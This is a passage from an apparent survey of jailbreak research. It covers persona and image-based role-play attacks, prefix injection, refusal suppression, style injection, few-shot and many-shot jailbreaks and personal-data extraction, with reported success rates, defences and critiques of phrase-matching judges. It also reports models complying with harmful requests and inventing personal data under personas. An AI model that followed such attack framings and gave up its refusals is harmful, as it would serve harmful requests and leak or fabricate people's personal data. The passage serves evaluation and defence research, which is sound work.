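The Evil Confidant results support the first explanation. On GPT-4, the persona succeeded on none of the 32 requests as a user message and on 17 as the system prompt. The character was the same in both cases, but its instructions had more authority in the system prompt. However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against this kind of prompt in user messages, where people normally typed it.

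#### Harmless characters

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how harmless personas affect jailbreak attacks. They gave seven open text models system prompts that each described one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. They ran three existing jailbreak attacks, keeping the text of each attack fixed, and had GPT-4 judge whether each attack succeeded.

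Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded under any of the personalities. So adopting a personality isn't enough to stop a model from refusing, at least for these models and traits. Although a personality description is not a story, this result counts against the simplest version of the fiction explanation.

When an attack was used, the personality often had a large effect on the success rate. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one trait raised the success rate above the default. The largest increase was on Llama 2 7B, where a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. Of the other two attacks on that model, the same personality raised one by four points and left the other unchanged. Personality could also lower the success rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack's rate fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

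Everyday roles had similar effects. One attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded 14% of the time by default, 64% with the role of philosophy tutor, and 4% with the role of performance engineer.

To check whether the trait or its exact wording was responsible, the researchers rewrote each description ten times and repeated this attack on Llama 2 13B. The traits ranked in the same order, from openness with the highest average success rate (47%) to agreeableness with the lowest (18%), which gives some support to the idea that the character's traits matter. Wording also mattered. The original description of an agreeable person reduced success to 6%, below the default of 14%, while the rewritten versions averaged above the default.

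All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and the main tests used 50 requests per condition, so each request changes the success rate by two percentage points. The lesson for testing still seems sound: a success rate measured without a system prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for the same model in a product that gives it a name and a personality.

#### Looking for the character inside the model

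Park and colleagues also took the model's internal vectors just before it began to answer and trained a linear classifier to predict from them whether an attack would succeed. Its AUROC was about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then averaged the vectors for each of the six conditions (five personalities and the default) and measured how far each average lay along the classifier's direction. These positions had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rates.

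A classifier that predicts individual successes would be expected to give a higher average to conditions with more successes, so the correlation adds little. A more demanding test applied the direction learned from personality traits to the everyday roles, and gave an AUROC of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.61. Park and colleagues call the direction predictive and don't claim that it causes the outcome. The direction separates success from failure, not one character from another, so it is compatible with all three explanations.

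Research on fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) provides more direct evidence that models represent characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) connects internal persona features to the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrowly harmful data. This makes the third explanation more plausible, but because the result concerns characters acquired in training, it doesn't establish that a persona typed into a prompt activates the same features.

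In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data with six training objectives (the formulas that training optimises). They then tested the same models against five jailbreaks, including DAN and another role play, and measured how closely the models' answers to a questionnaire matched Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits.

The paper reports that the choice of training objective matters little after a short training run but a lot after a long one. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths problems, DAN worked best after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, and after DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. It worked least well after ORPO, which combines the two methods.

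The ranking changes when results are averaged over all five attacks and all lengths of training. On the maths data, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest attack success rate, at 8.5%. KL-regularised training, which penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, had the highest, at 11.5%. On the other three datasets, the six averages were within 1.6 percentage points of each other and their confidence intervals overlapped. The claim that the training objective matters therefore depends on the results from the longest training runs.

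Dark traits increased most under supervised fine-tuning and hardly at all under ORPO or KL-regularised training. Yet the KL-regularised model had the highest average attack success on the maths data, so a model can evidently be vulnerable to jailbreaks without having a darker default character. This is only weak evidence against the third explanation, because the questionnaire measures a model's default character, while a persona attack supplies a new one.

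Overall, the evidence most directly supports instruction-following. The character's traits also seem to affect how well an attack works, in ways that depend on the model and the attack.

### A persona carried by an image

With a VLM, an attacker can put the character in a picture. *Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combined a generated portrait of a disreputable character, a short written description and the harmful request in a single image. The typed message, harmless by itself, asked the model to act as the person shown. An attempt counted as successful if one automatic judge rated the answer harmful and another rated it relevant to the request.

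The researchers compared this with the same characters described in typed text next to a blank image. The table gives success rates on two sets of harmful requests, RedTeam-2K and HarmBench. All the models are from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | RedTeam-2K, text | RedTeam-2K, image | HarmBench, text | HarmBench, image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 25% | 38% | 39% | 42% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 3% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
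| OmniLMM 12B | 28% | 29% | 27% | 32% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 28% | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | not tested | not tested | 27% | 38% |

The image version did better in eight of the nine comparisons, with an average lead of about eight points across all nine. Without Qwen-VL-Chat, the average lead drops to four points. On HarmBench, OmniLMM gave harmful answers to 31% of the plain typed requests, and adding the portrait and role play raised that by about one point.

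The comparison also changes two things at once, because the image version moves both the character and the request into the picture. A narrower experiment kept the request in the picture and the character's description, and removed only the portrait. The success rate on RedTeam-2K fell by about 3 percentage points on OmniLMM and by 9 to 11 points on the other three models. The 3-point difference could be noise, since the paper reports both 28.5% and 31.25% for the full attack on OmniLMM with the same dataset.

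Ma and colleagues also replaced parts of the character with those of "a benign person" but kept the role-play instruction. On InternVL, the attack's success rate fell from 28% to 10% with a benign portrait and to 12% with a benign description. Because the instruction stayed in place, this is better evidence than the personality study that the character itself matters. The effect was much smaller on OmniLMM, where a benign description made almost no difference.

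One objection is that Ma and colleagues tailored each character to a request, so the portrait and description also revealed the topic. They helped to answer this by using a language model to generate and refine characters meant to work with any request. Park and colleagues note that researchers had already automated the writing of personas for text attacks in 2023. The best character Ma and colleagues found for LLaVA succeeded on 45% of new requests, compared with 38% for tailored characters. It succeeded on 33% with Qwen-VL-Chat, 28% with InternVL and 25% with OmniLMM. A character can therefore work without hinting at the topic, though the search selected characters for high success rates.

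### What a persona can do for a personal-data request

A persona can stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't give the model any information about the person in the photograph. Most of the studies above used requests for harmful instructions or text, which a model can often produce from general knowledge. A model can reliably give a stranger's birthday only if it has that particular fact.

Suppose a tester shows a model 100 portraits and asks for each person's birthday, and the model has learned five of the birthdays in training. Without a persona in the prompt, the model refuses 80 times, answers "I don't know" 19 times and gives one correct date. The tester then adds a persona, and the model stops refusing entirely.

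In 100 answers, the model gives five correct birthdays whether or not the character is allowed to admit ignorance. In the other 95, the model says it doesn't know if the character may admit ignorance, and invents a date if the character must always have an answer. The overall disclosure rate, the share of all answers (refusals included) that contain personal data, rises from 1% to 5% in the first case and to 100% in the second.

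Real personas often resemble the second case. Shen and colleagues found that DAN-style prompts told the model to make up an answer when it didn't have one, and a typical prompt also told it to pretend to have internet access. A model playing a character that can supposedly do anything may therefore invent an address when it doesn't have the real one.

The risk of a true disclosure is therefore highest where the model already has the information. If a name is printed on a badge in the picture, or the model can recognise a celebrity's face, its refusal may be the only safeguard. A model playing an unscrupulous character may guess at someone's religion or health when it would otherwise have declined, but the persona does not make the guess more accurate. If the model has learned nothing about a private person, any specific address it gives for them is almost certainly invented.

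Wei and colleagues tested text-only models with just two prompts asking for memorised personal data. GPT-4 disclosed personal data in response to at least one of them when asked directly. It disclosed none under the AIM and Evil Confidant personas or either developer-mode prompt. The model may have recognised the personas as an attack or answered off topic, and the test didn't distinguish between the two.

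Two further prompts were designed to make the model invent personal details about itself. GPT-4 didn't do so when asked plainly, but did under one of the developer-mode prompts. Two prompts of each kind are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a persona can reduce disclosure and encourage invention in the same model.

Computer-generated faces can be used to measure how often a model invents personal data, since any birthday it gives for them must be made up. If a persona raises disclosure as much for these faces as for photographs of well-known people, most of the increase is probably invention. A tester should also try a harmless character that doesn't claim to be free of rules, because Park and colleagues' results suggest that even a harmless role can change how a model responds.

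## Attacks that constrain the wording of the answer

Many persona prompts also dictate how the answer must begin or which words it must avoid, but such rules can work without a persona. Prefix injection requires the answer to open with agreement, refusal suppression forbids phrases common in refusals, and style injection demands a writing style that a standard refusal would break. An editor or a teacher could reasonably set such rules, and a model can follow any of them and still decline the request.

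### Prefix injection

Take again the model trained not to reveal how detective novels end, and a user who tells it to open its answer with delight at the question. The model can ignore that instruction and refuse at once, or it can write the opening and refuse afterwards. If $a$ is the probability that it writes the opening, then

$$P(\text{refusal}) = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

where $r_1$ is the probability of a refusal after the opening and $r_0$ the probability of one without it. Suppose $r_0$ is 95%, $r_1$ is 10%, and the model writes the opening nine times in ten. It then refuses only 18.5% of the time. If the required opening is a plain greeting, the model may write it every time, but refusals often follow greetings, so $r_1$ stays close to $r_0$ and little changes.

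The instruction to open with a set line looks harmless because people often specify the first line of letters and speeches, which keeps $a$ high. Pretraining keeps $r_1$ low, but a refusal can still follow. For example, the reply "What a delightful question! The answer is waiting for you on the last page" obeys the instruction without revealing the answer.

Prefilling the opening, instead of asking the model to write it, sets $a$ to 1, which isolates $r_1$. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) prefilled the answers of four small open text models. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short agreeing phrase cut the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but also checked the content and found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text.

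A linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors rated the requests the model answered and those it refused as equally harmful. This is partly true by construction, because the classifier used the vector at the last token of the prompt, which words added after the prompt can't change. But the result also shows that the model answered the harmful requests despite a strong internal signal of harm.

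Kwon then added the direction that represents harm back into the model's vectors while it wrote. Adding it during the first half of the answer brought the refusal rate back to 42%, the same as adding it throughout. The rate was 6% when Kwon added it during the second half, at double strength. The answers were 18 tokens long after the opening, so "the first half" means roughly the first dozen tokens.

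Kwon's most useful experiment used a base model with no safety training. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the model's answer to the prefilled words, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. An agreeing opening therefore seems to work mainly through ordinary text continuation, and doesn't need to switch off a safety mechanism.

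Under the same attack, Qwen2.5 7B still refused 24% of requests and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 refused 15%. Developers can also train models to refuse in this case. *INSEP* (2026), a defence for open models, trains a model to refuse after openings drawn at random from a pool of 86, which range from terse phrases to headings and numbered steps, and then tests it on different ones. A model trained on a single opening might learn to refuse only after that one.

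Prefix injection is weaker than prefilling because the model has to write the opening itself. The instruction to do so is also in the prompt, where it can change how the model represents the request, so Kwon's results apply to what happens after the opening, not to whether the model writes it.

### Refusal suppression

Refusal suppression works on the same first words from the other side. Instead of adding an opening, it removes the usual ones. Let $F$ be the set of forbidden openings and $p(w)$ the probability of an opening $w$. If the instruction removed $F$ completely and changed nothing else, the new probabilities would be

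$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)}{1 - p(F)} \quad \text{for } w \notin F$$

Suppose the model begins with a stock refusal 98% of the time, an unusual refusal 0.5% of the time, and the novel's ending 1.5% of the time. Without the stock refusals, only the other two options remain, and the ending is still three times as likely as the unusual refusal. The chance that the model reveals the ending therefore rises from 1.5% to 75%.

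Real instructions make the forbidden words less likely without ruling them out, and they can also make unusual refusals more likely. The calculation still shows why relying on a few stock refusals, as Llama 2 7B Chat did, is risky. The first-tokens account explains why the model tends to finish the ending once it has started on it.

The rules look harmless because many people dislike apologies and disclaimers, and a newspaper could ban both from its book reviews. A model can also follow the rules and still decline. For example, "That secret belongs to the last chapter, and I will keep it there" contains no apology, disclaimer or usual refusal words.

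### Style injection

A style constraint can discourage refusals without mentioning them. Wei and colleagues give the example of banning long words, which they argue makes a model's professionally written refusals unlikely. Stock refusals are full of words like "information" and "appropriate", which a ban on long words makes less probable. A ban on punctuation breaks up the polite sentences in which these words appear.

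It is normal for someone writing for children or language learners to ask for short words. The constraint blocks only the refusal wording that the model was trained on most. The model can still easily refuse in short words without punctuation, such as "No I will not spoil the end for you".

Wei and colleagues also tried asking for the answer in JSON, a common way of writing structured data as labelled fields. A model can still refuse in JSON, for example with a field called "ending" and the value "kept secret". The likelier problem is mismatched generalisation, since safety training may contain few refusals written as data. Style injection can therefore work in two ways, because the usual refusal may break the wording rule or the model may rarely have refused in the requested format.

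A style constraint that makes a refusal less likely can also prevent the model from revealing some correct personal data. For example, a model limited to short words can't give a long surname or street name.

### Is it the rule, or just a strange prompt?

Wei and colleagues included controls in their 2023 tests because a long list of odd rules might confuse a model regardless of what the rules say. The table compares the GPT-4 results for prefix injection and refusal suppression with those for style injection and for Claude v1.3. Each figure is the number of the 32 harmful requests that received an on-topic answer.

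| Instruction | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Open with a greeting (control) | 2 | 0 |
| Open with enthusiastic agreement | 7 | 0 |
| Rules that invite apologies (control) | 0 | 0 |
| Rules that forbid refusal phrases | 8 | 5 |
| Short words, no punctuation | 7 | 8 |
| Answer in JSON | 11 | 3 |

The control for refusal suppression is the more convincing of the two. It keeps the attack's layout and approximate length but reverses its rules. If the wording made no difference, a gap of eight answered requests to none would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries. Rules that encourage apologies might push the model towards refusing, but this could explain very little of the gap, because the model answered only one plain request without them.

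The evidence for prefix injection is weaker. Even if every request that changed went the same way, a gap of five requests could arise by chance about one time in sixteen. The enthusiastic opening was also much longer than the greeting used as a control and sounded like a film villain, so the two differed in length and tone as well as agreement. Kwon's work strengthens the evidence because six agreeing openings of different lengths and wordings, written directly into the answer, cut refusals from 100% to between 0% and 37%, and most cut them to 7% or less.

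Style injection had no control of its own, so its results are hard to interpret. The short-word rules had the same layout as refusal suppression and didn't mention apologies or disclaimers, yet they worked about as well on GPT-4 and slightly better on Claude v1.3. Perhaps they also blocked the standard refusal, as Wei and colleagues suggest, or perhaps any demanding list of rules helps. Testing a list that a stock refusal would satisfy, such as British spelling and at most three sentences, could separate the two explanations, but none of the 30 methods in the study used such a list.

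### Style and safety training

Later work suggests that style instructions affect refusals even when they leave the model plenty of room to refuse. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) noted that requests in standard jailbreak tests often contain a style instruction. In "create a list of famous lighthouses", the first four words set the style and the rest is the subject. The researchers had GPT-4o delete the style words from 2,134 harmful requests without rephrasing anything, then compared how often 36 text models gave harmful answers to the original and shortened versions. GPT-4o also judged the answers.

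The version with the style words succeeded more often on 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models showed the largest increases, while Llama and Gemma models showed small ones or none. The effect did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

Deleting "create a list of" removes a request as well as a style. A model that receives only "famous lighthouses" has to guess what the user wants, and it may reply with a question or a general description that a judge would rate harmless. Xiao and colleagues also found the effect in a controlled experiment with artificial style patterns, which makes this problem less worrying. But the missing request probably still accounts for part of the effect measured in the main test.

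Xiao and colleagues think models are less likely to refuse when asked for a list or a poem because they have learned to associate those styles with harmless requests, since nearly all the examples they have seen in those styles were harmless. Consistent with this, the style words that raised attack success in the OLMo models appeared more often in those models' training data, which is public.

One study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, rewritten to ask for lists or poems. Every fine-tuned version was somewhat less safe than the original model, as earlier studies had also found, but attack success rose most when the harmful requests used the style of the training data. It made little difference whether the style words came at the start or the end of the instruction, so the model had not simply learned to react to a fixed opening phrase. Adding examples without style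 words to the training data removed much of the increase.

Training can also repair the damage. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 instructions in one style and added 50 examples of safe responses to harmful requests. They either kept the original mixed wording of these examples or rewrote them in the same style as the instructions. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in attack success on requests in the training style.

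| Model and style | No safety examples | 50 in mixed wording | 50 in the same style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, poems | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, legal documents | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

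Styled data therefore weakens refusals when it contains only compliant answers, but strengthens them when it includes a small share of refusals in the same style. The improvement was clearest in Shakespearean English, a style in which Qwen2.5 3B answered many harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Adding refusals in that style cut attack success by 50 points. This is encouraging for defences against style injection, though a developer could anticipate the styles tested, and an attacker can invent new ones. Xiao and colleagues report that the protection also held for some styles missing from the training data.

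All of these were text models. A language model is turned into a VLM partly by training it on many harmless questions about pictures, often with short factual answers. If the same association forms, the VLM would rarely refuse when asked for a brief answer about a picture, but this experiment doesn't test that.

#### The tone of the question

*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) varies the style of the request instead of the answer. It tests 16 text models on 512 harmful requests rewritten in eleven tones, such as fearful, polite and threatening. On one set of 200 requests, the share of harmful answers from Llama 3.3 70B rose from 10.5% with the original wording to 63% with rewrites by GPT-4.1.

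Those figures appear to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked. The paper also gives a rate for each tone on the same 200 requests. These rates range from 2.3% for passive-aggressive to 13.8% for curious, with an average of 7.4%. The original wording succeeded 10.4% of the time, averaged over the 16 models. On average, then, a single tone did no better than the original wording, although a few gentle tones may have helped slightly. Most of the reported increase seems to come from having eleven attempts instead of one.

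Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the styled requests in neutral language before giving them to the models. For Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 14%, close to the rate for the original wording. On another set of requests, the rate fell from 73% to 15%, far below the 60% for the original wording. In that case, the rewriting must have removed more than the added tone, and GPT-4.1 may have softened the requests themselves.

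### When the judge looks for phrases

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and to treat any answer without one as a successful attack. This method is fast, free and reproducible, but it works poorly for attacks that forbid those phrases, because it counts a refusal worded differently as a success.

Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that contain a listed phrase, and $f$ the share of other answers that contain one. The measured refusal rate is

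$$m = r\,s + (1-r)\,f$$

An attack can lower $m$ by changing $s$ and $f$ while $r$ stays the same. Suppose a model receives 100 plain requests for the endings of novels. It refuses 90 of them, always with a stock phrase, and answers the other 10, apologizing for the spoiler in four of those answers. The judge counts these four as refusals too, for a total of 94, so the attack success rate is 6%. The tester then forbids apologies and refusal phrases. The model refuses the same 90 requests, but it uses a stock phrase in only 30 refusals and drops the apologies from its answers. The judge now counts 30 refusals, so the attack success rate rises to 70%, although the model reveals the same 10 endings as before.

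A tester can correct for this by labelling a sample of answers by hand under each attack, which gives estimates of $s$ and $f$, and then solving for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $f$ is zero under the attack and $s$ is one third, so a measured rate of 30% gives back the true 90%. Using the values of $s$ and $f$ from the plain requests would give the wrong answer. (Wei and colleagues labelled every answer by hand, so their results for refusal suppression don't have this problem.)

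The other two devices can also cause scoring errors. *PandaGuard* (2025), a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, includes a judge that checks only how an answer begins, so it would count a refusal that follows a required cheerful opening as a successful attack. The judge's list of refusal openings includes "Hello!", so it would score every answer that obeyed Wei and colleagues' greeting control as a refusal, whatever came next. Under a ban on punctuation, "I can't" becomes "I cant", which an exact search misses. A refusal in JSON begins with a bracket, so a judge that checks only the opening would miss it.

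Phrase lists also misclassify answers when no such attack is used. According to *REFLECTOR* (2026), they count an attack as successful when the model merely remarks that something is illegal or outputs a row of symbols. The list that Park and colleagues use as a second judge includes "As an", so a harmful answer with a sentence beginning "As an example" would be counted as a refusal. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that the use of refusal keywords varies widely between models, so even a comparison of two models on plain requests can be wrong.

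Researchers still rely on the method because it scales. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 answers. It also reports a language model's verdicts and acknowledges that the list may miss creative or implicit refusals.

#### How large the error can be

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared judges on eight attacks, three open text models and 50 harmful requests. The attacks did not include any of the three devices described here, but the results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96% of the time according to phrase matching, but 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers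 read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 were the request translated back into English, which contained no refusal phrase but did not answer the request.

Repeated attempts make the error worse. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat each plain request 100 times, with no attack, and counted a request as successful if any answer passed. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 100%, since one odd answer in a hundred is enough. The content-based judge gave 50%, which is still high without an attack, but the researchers didn't check that judge against human labels.

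*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automatic judges with human ratings. Five people rated 1,361 answers to 17 jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the human raters did, the largest error of the nine judges. It also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). A developer who uses phrase matching to compare attacks could therefore work on the wrong one.

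The alternative that Souly and colleagues propose gives a refusal zero and scores other answers by their content:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model supplies all three values, with the last two rescaled to between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.01 and the rank correlation was 0.85.

Souly and colleagues explain the exaggerated success rates by arguing that jailbreaks make models less capable. Across 37 attacks, those that produced fewer refusals also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. This explanation is plausible for constraints on wording, which force a model to write unnaturally. However, the study identified refusals in this comparison by phrase matching. An attack that garbles a model's output will reduce both the refusal phrases and the exam score, so some of the correlation could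 come from the use of phrase matching.

#### The trap in tests of personal data

Scoring answers by how specific and convincing they are doesn't carry over well to personal data, because an invented street address for a computer-generated face would receive the highest score.

Shahariar and colleagues compared their three refusal judges, phrase matching and two language models, with human labels on 200 answers. Phrase matching agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79, compared with 0.87 and 0.86 for the language models. This is good agreement overall, but agreement could be much lower for any one attack. They also stopped every answer after 20 tokens, which is shorter than the opening that their prefix attack requires, so a model that obeyed would be cut off before it either answered or refused.

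Missed refusals also distort the conditional disclosure rate. Suppose a VLM refuses 90 of 100 questions about people's addresses and gives an address in the other 10. Every non-refusing answer discloses an address, so the conditional rate is 100%. If an attack causes the judge to miss 60 of the refusals, the judge counts 70 non-refusals, only 10 of which disclose an address, and the rate drops to 14%. The attack would seem to make the model refuse less often and disclose less when it answers, though neither has changed.

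The overall disclosure rate is 10% in both cases because it doesn't depend on recognising a refusal. The *VisualLeakBench* test by Wang and colleagues similarly checks each answer for personal data first.

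## Few-shot attacks

A few-shot attack puts worked examples before the base request. Each example is a question that the model should refuse, followed by an answer. The model then tends to answer the base request too, because every earlier question has an answer.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and GPT-3 was the first model to show it, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025).

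Suppose a user writes "cork: zib", "nail: tol", "feather: zib", "coin: tol" and "cannonball:". A capable model will probably write "tol", although the user never explained that "zib" is for things that float. The examples also show that every item gets one of the two labels, so if the last item were "Tuesday", the model might well write "zib" or "tol" even though neither fits.

Few-shot attacks exploit this tendency to fill in an answer. For example, the model trained not to reveal how detective novels end is likely to name a murderer if the prompt already lists several questions about endings, each followed by the murderer's name.

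Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, describe this as a weighing of evidence. They treat the model as a mixture of a safe mode $s$ and a harmful mode $h$. After examples $d_1, \dots, d_k$, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

$$\log\frac{P(h \mid d_1,\dots,d_k)}{P(s \mid d_1,\dots,d_k)} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}, h)}{P(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}, s)}$$

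Here $\lambda$ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, which safety training makes small but not zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1%, so the odds of the harmful mode are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each example is twice as likely under the harmful mode as under the safe one. Each example then doubles the odds, and after seven they are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%. An example of a refusal lowers the odds.

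It is less clear that real models contain two such modes. The researchers found that internal vectors from Qwen3-VL 8B fit two clusters better than one, three or four. But the clusters might just separate refusals from answers, whose vectors would differ under almost any theory.

### Three forms of the attack

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested a version called few-shot JSON, which frames the request as work on a dataset. In a harmless equivalent, a user claims to be building a spoiler filter and supplies several JSON records, each with a question about a novel and its ending, but leaves the answer in the last record blank. The stated purpose makes the answer look like data rather than help. The attack also relies on the format, because refusals in JSON may be rare in the model's training data. Wei and colleagues class it as a mix of style injection and prefix injection, since the completed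 records act as a long opening to the answer.

The few-shot attack worked on 17 of the 32 harmful requests with GPT-4, six more than a plain demand for JSON. It worked on two with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with Claude v1.3. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 also failed to answer a harmless control question correctly under this attack.

In another version, the attacker invents earlier turns of a conversation in which the assistant has already answered similar questions. This relies on the model staying consistent with what looks like its own past behaviour. The attack usually needs an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, because ordinary chat windows don't let users write the assistant's turns. However, the dialogue doesn't seem to have to look real. When researchers swapped, translated or replaced the labels that mark the speakers, the attack still worked, and apparently slightly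 better. A filter that looks only for the standard labels would therefore miss it.

The many-shot attack extends the invented dialogue to hundreds of examples. It relies on a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. The largest windows grew from around 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

### The many-shot result

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposed using a few examples both to attack a model and to defend it. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured the effect of using many more. The models they tested, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, all date from 2023.

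On Claude 2.0, five examples did nothing for requests such as those for violent or deceptive content, while 256 worked consistently. A classifier that detects refusals decided what counted as a success. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also found that the improvement followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

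The left side is the average negative log-probability of a particular harmful answer, so a lower value means the answer is more likely. $C$ sets the starting level, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate. $K$ is the floor, and if it is above zero, the probability levels off below 100% however many examples the prompt contains.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the answer is the murderer's surname and $K = 0$. If $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, 64 examples give $8/\sqrt{64} = 1$, so the probability is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The table compares this model with one with a higher $C$ and one with a lower exponent.

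| Examples | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=16$, $\alpha=0.5$ | $C=8$, $\alpha=0.25$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

Doubling $C$ makes the model look much safer when the prompt is short, but an attacker can undo the gain with four times as many examples. Halving the exponent leaves the result for one example unchanged, yet reaching 37% now takes 4,096 examples instead of 64. (For an answer several sentences long, the probability of any exact wording is tiny, so the formula tracks the trend and doesn't give a success rate.)

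This difference matters because safety training mostly raised $C$. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the exponent didn't fall in either. They got the same result when they trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples. Such training may be enough for a model with a short context window, but in a long one it only increases the number of examples the attack needs.

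Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. Results on harmless tasks also followed power laws. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. If the same mechanism drives both the attack and learning from harmless examples, removing the vulnerability could also damage a useful ability. The similar curves are only modest evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because different processes can produce power laws.

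The choice of examples also affected whether the attack worked. Examples only from the category "discrimination" failed on requests about deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception.

### Later work and mitigations

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that a long context can weaken refusals even when it contains no harmful examples. In the paper's initial tests, OpenAI's o3 was more likely to carry out a harmful task in the middle of a long series of steps than when asked directly. Length could therefore explain some of the many-shot effect, but not all of it, since the discrimination examples failed where a more varied set worked.

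Changes to the prompt have had mixed success as a defence. Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 examples and succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Putting a few examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%. Warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%, but the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the warned model would refuse.

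A defence called SafeEnd adds a single example of a safe response after the attacker's text. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces attack success on open and commercial models while largely preserving their usefulness. The paper's explanation is that harmful examples gradually move the model's representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal, and the safe example counteracts this shift. The position of examples may matter more than their number, since SafeEnd's single example comes last and can outweigh hundreds of harmful ones, whereas the weak defence on Claude 2.0 put its refusals first.

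### Personal data in text models

In *PIG*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested in-context attacks for extracting personal data on six text models, all from 2024 or earlier. In one experiment, they placed data such as addresses and bank account numbers in the system prompt and tried to make the model reveal them. They aimed for an answer that contained a possible value for the requested data. The table shows their attack success rates for a simple extraction prompt and for a prompt with five examples. For the last two columns, they also instructed the model in the system prompt to follow a privacy policy.

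| Model | Simple prompt | Five examples | Simple prompt, with policy | Five examples, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 94% | 4% | 15% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 99.6% | 2.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 99% | 0.7% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 9% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

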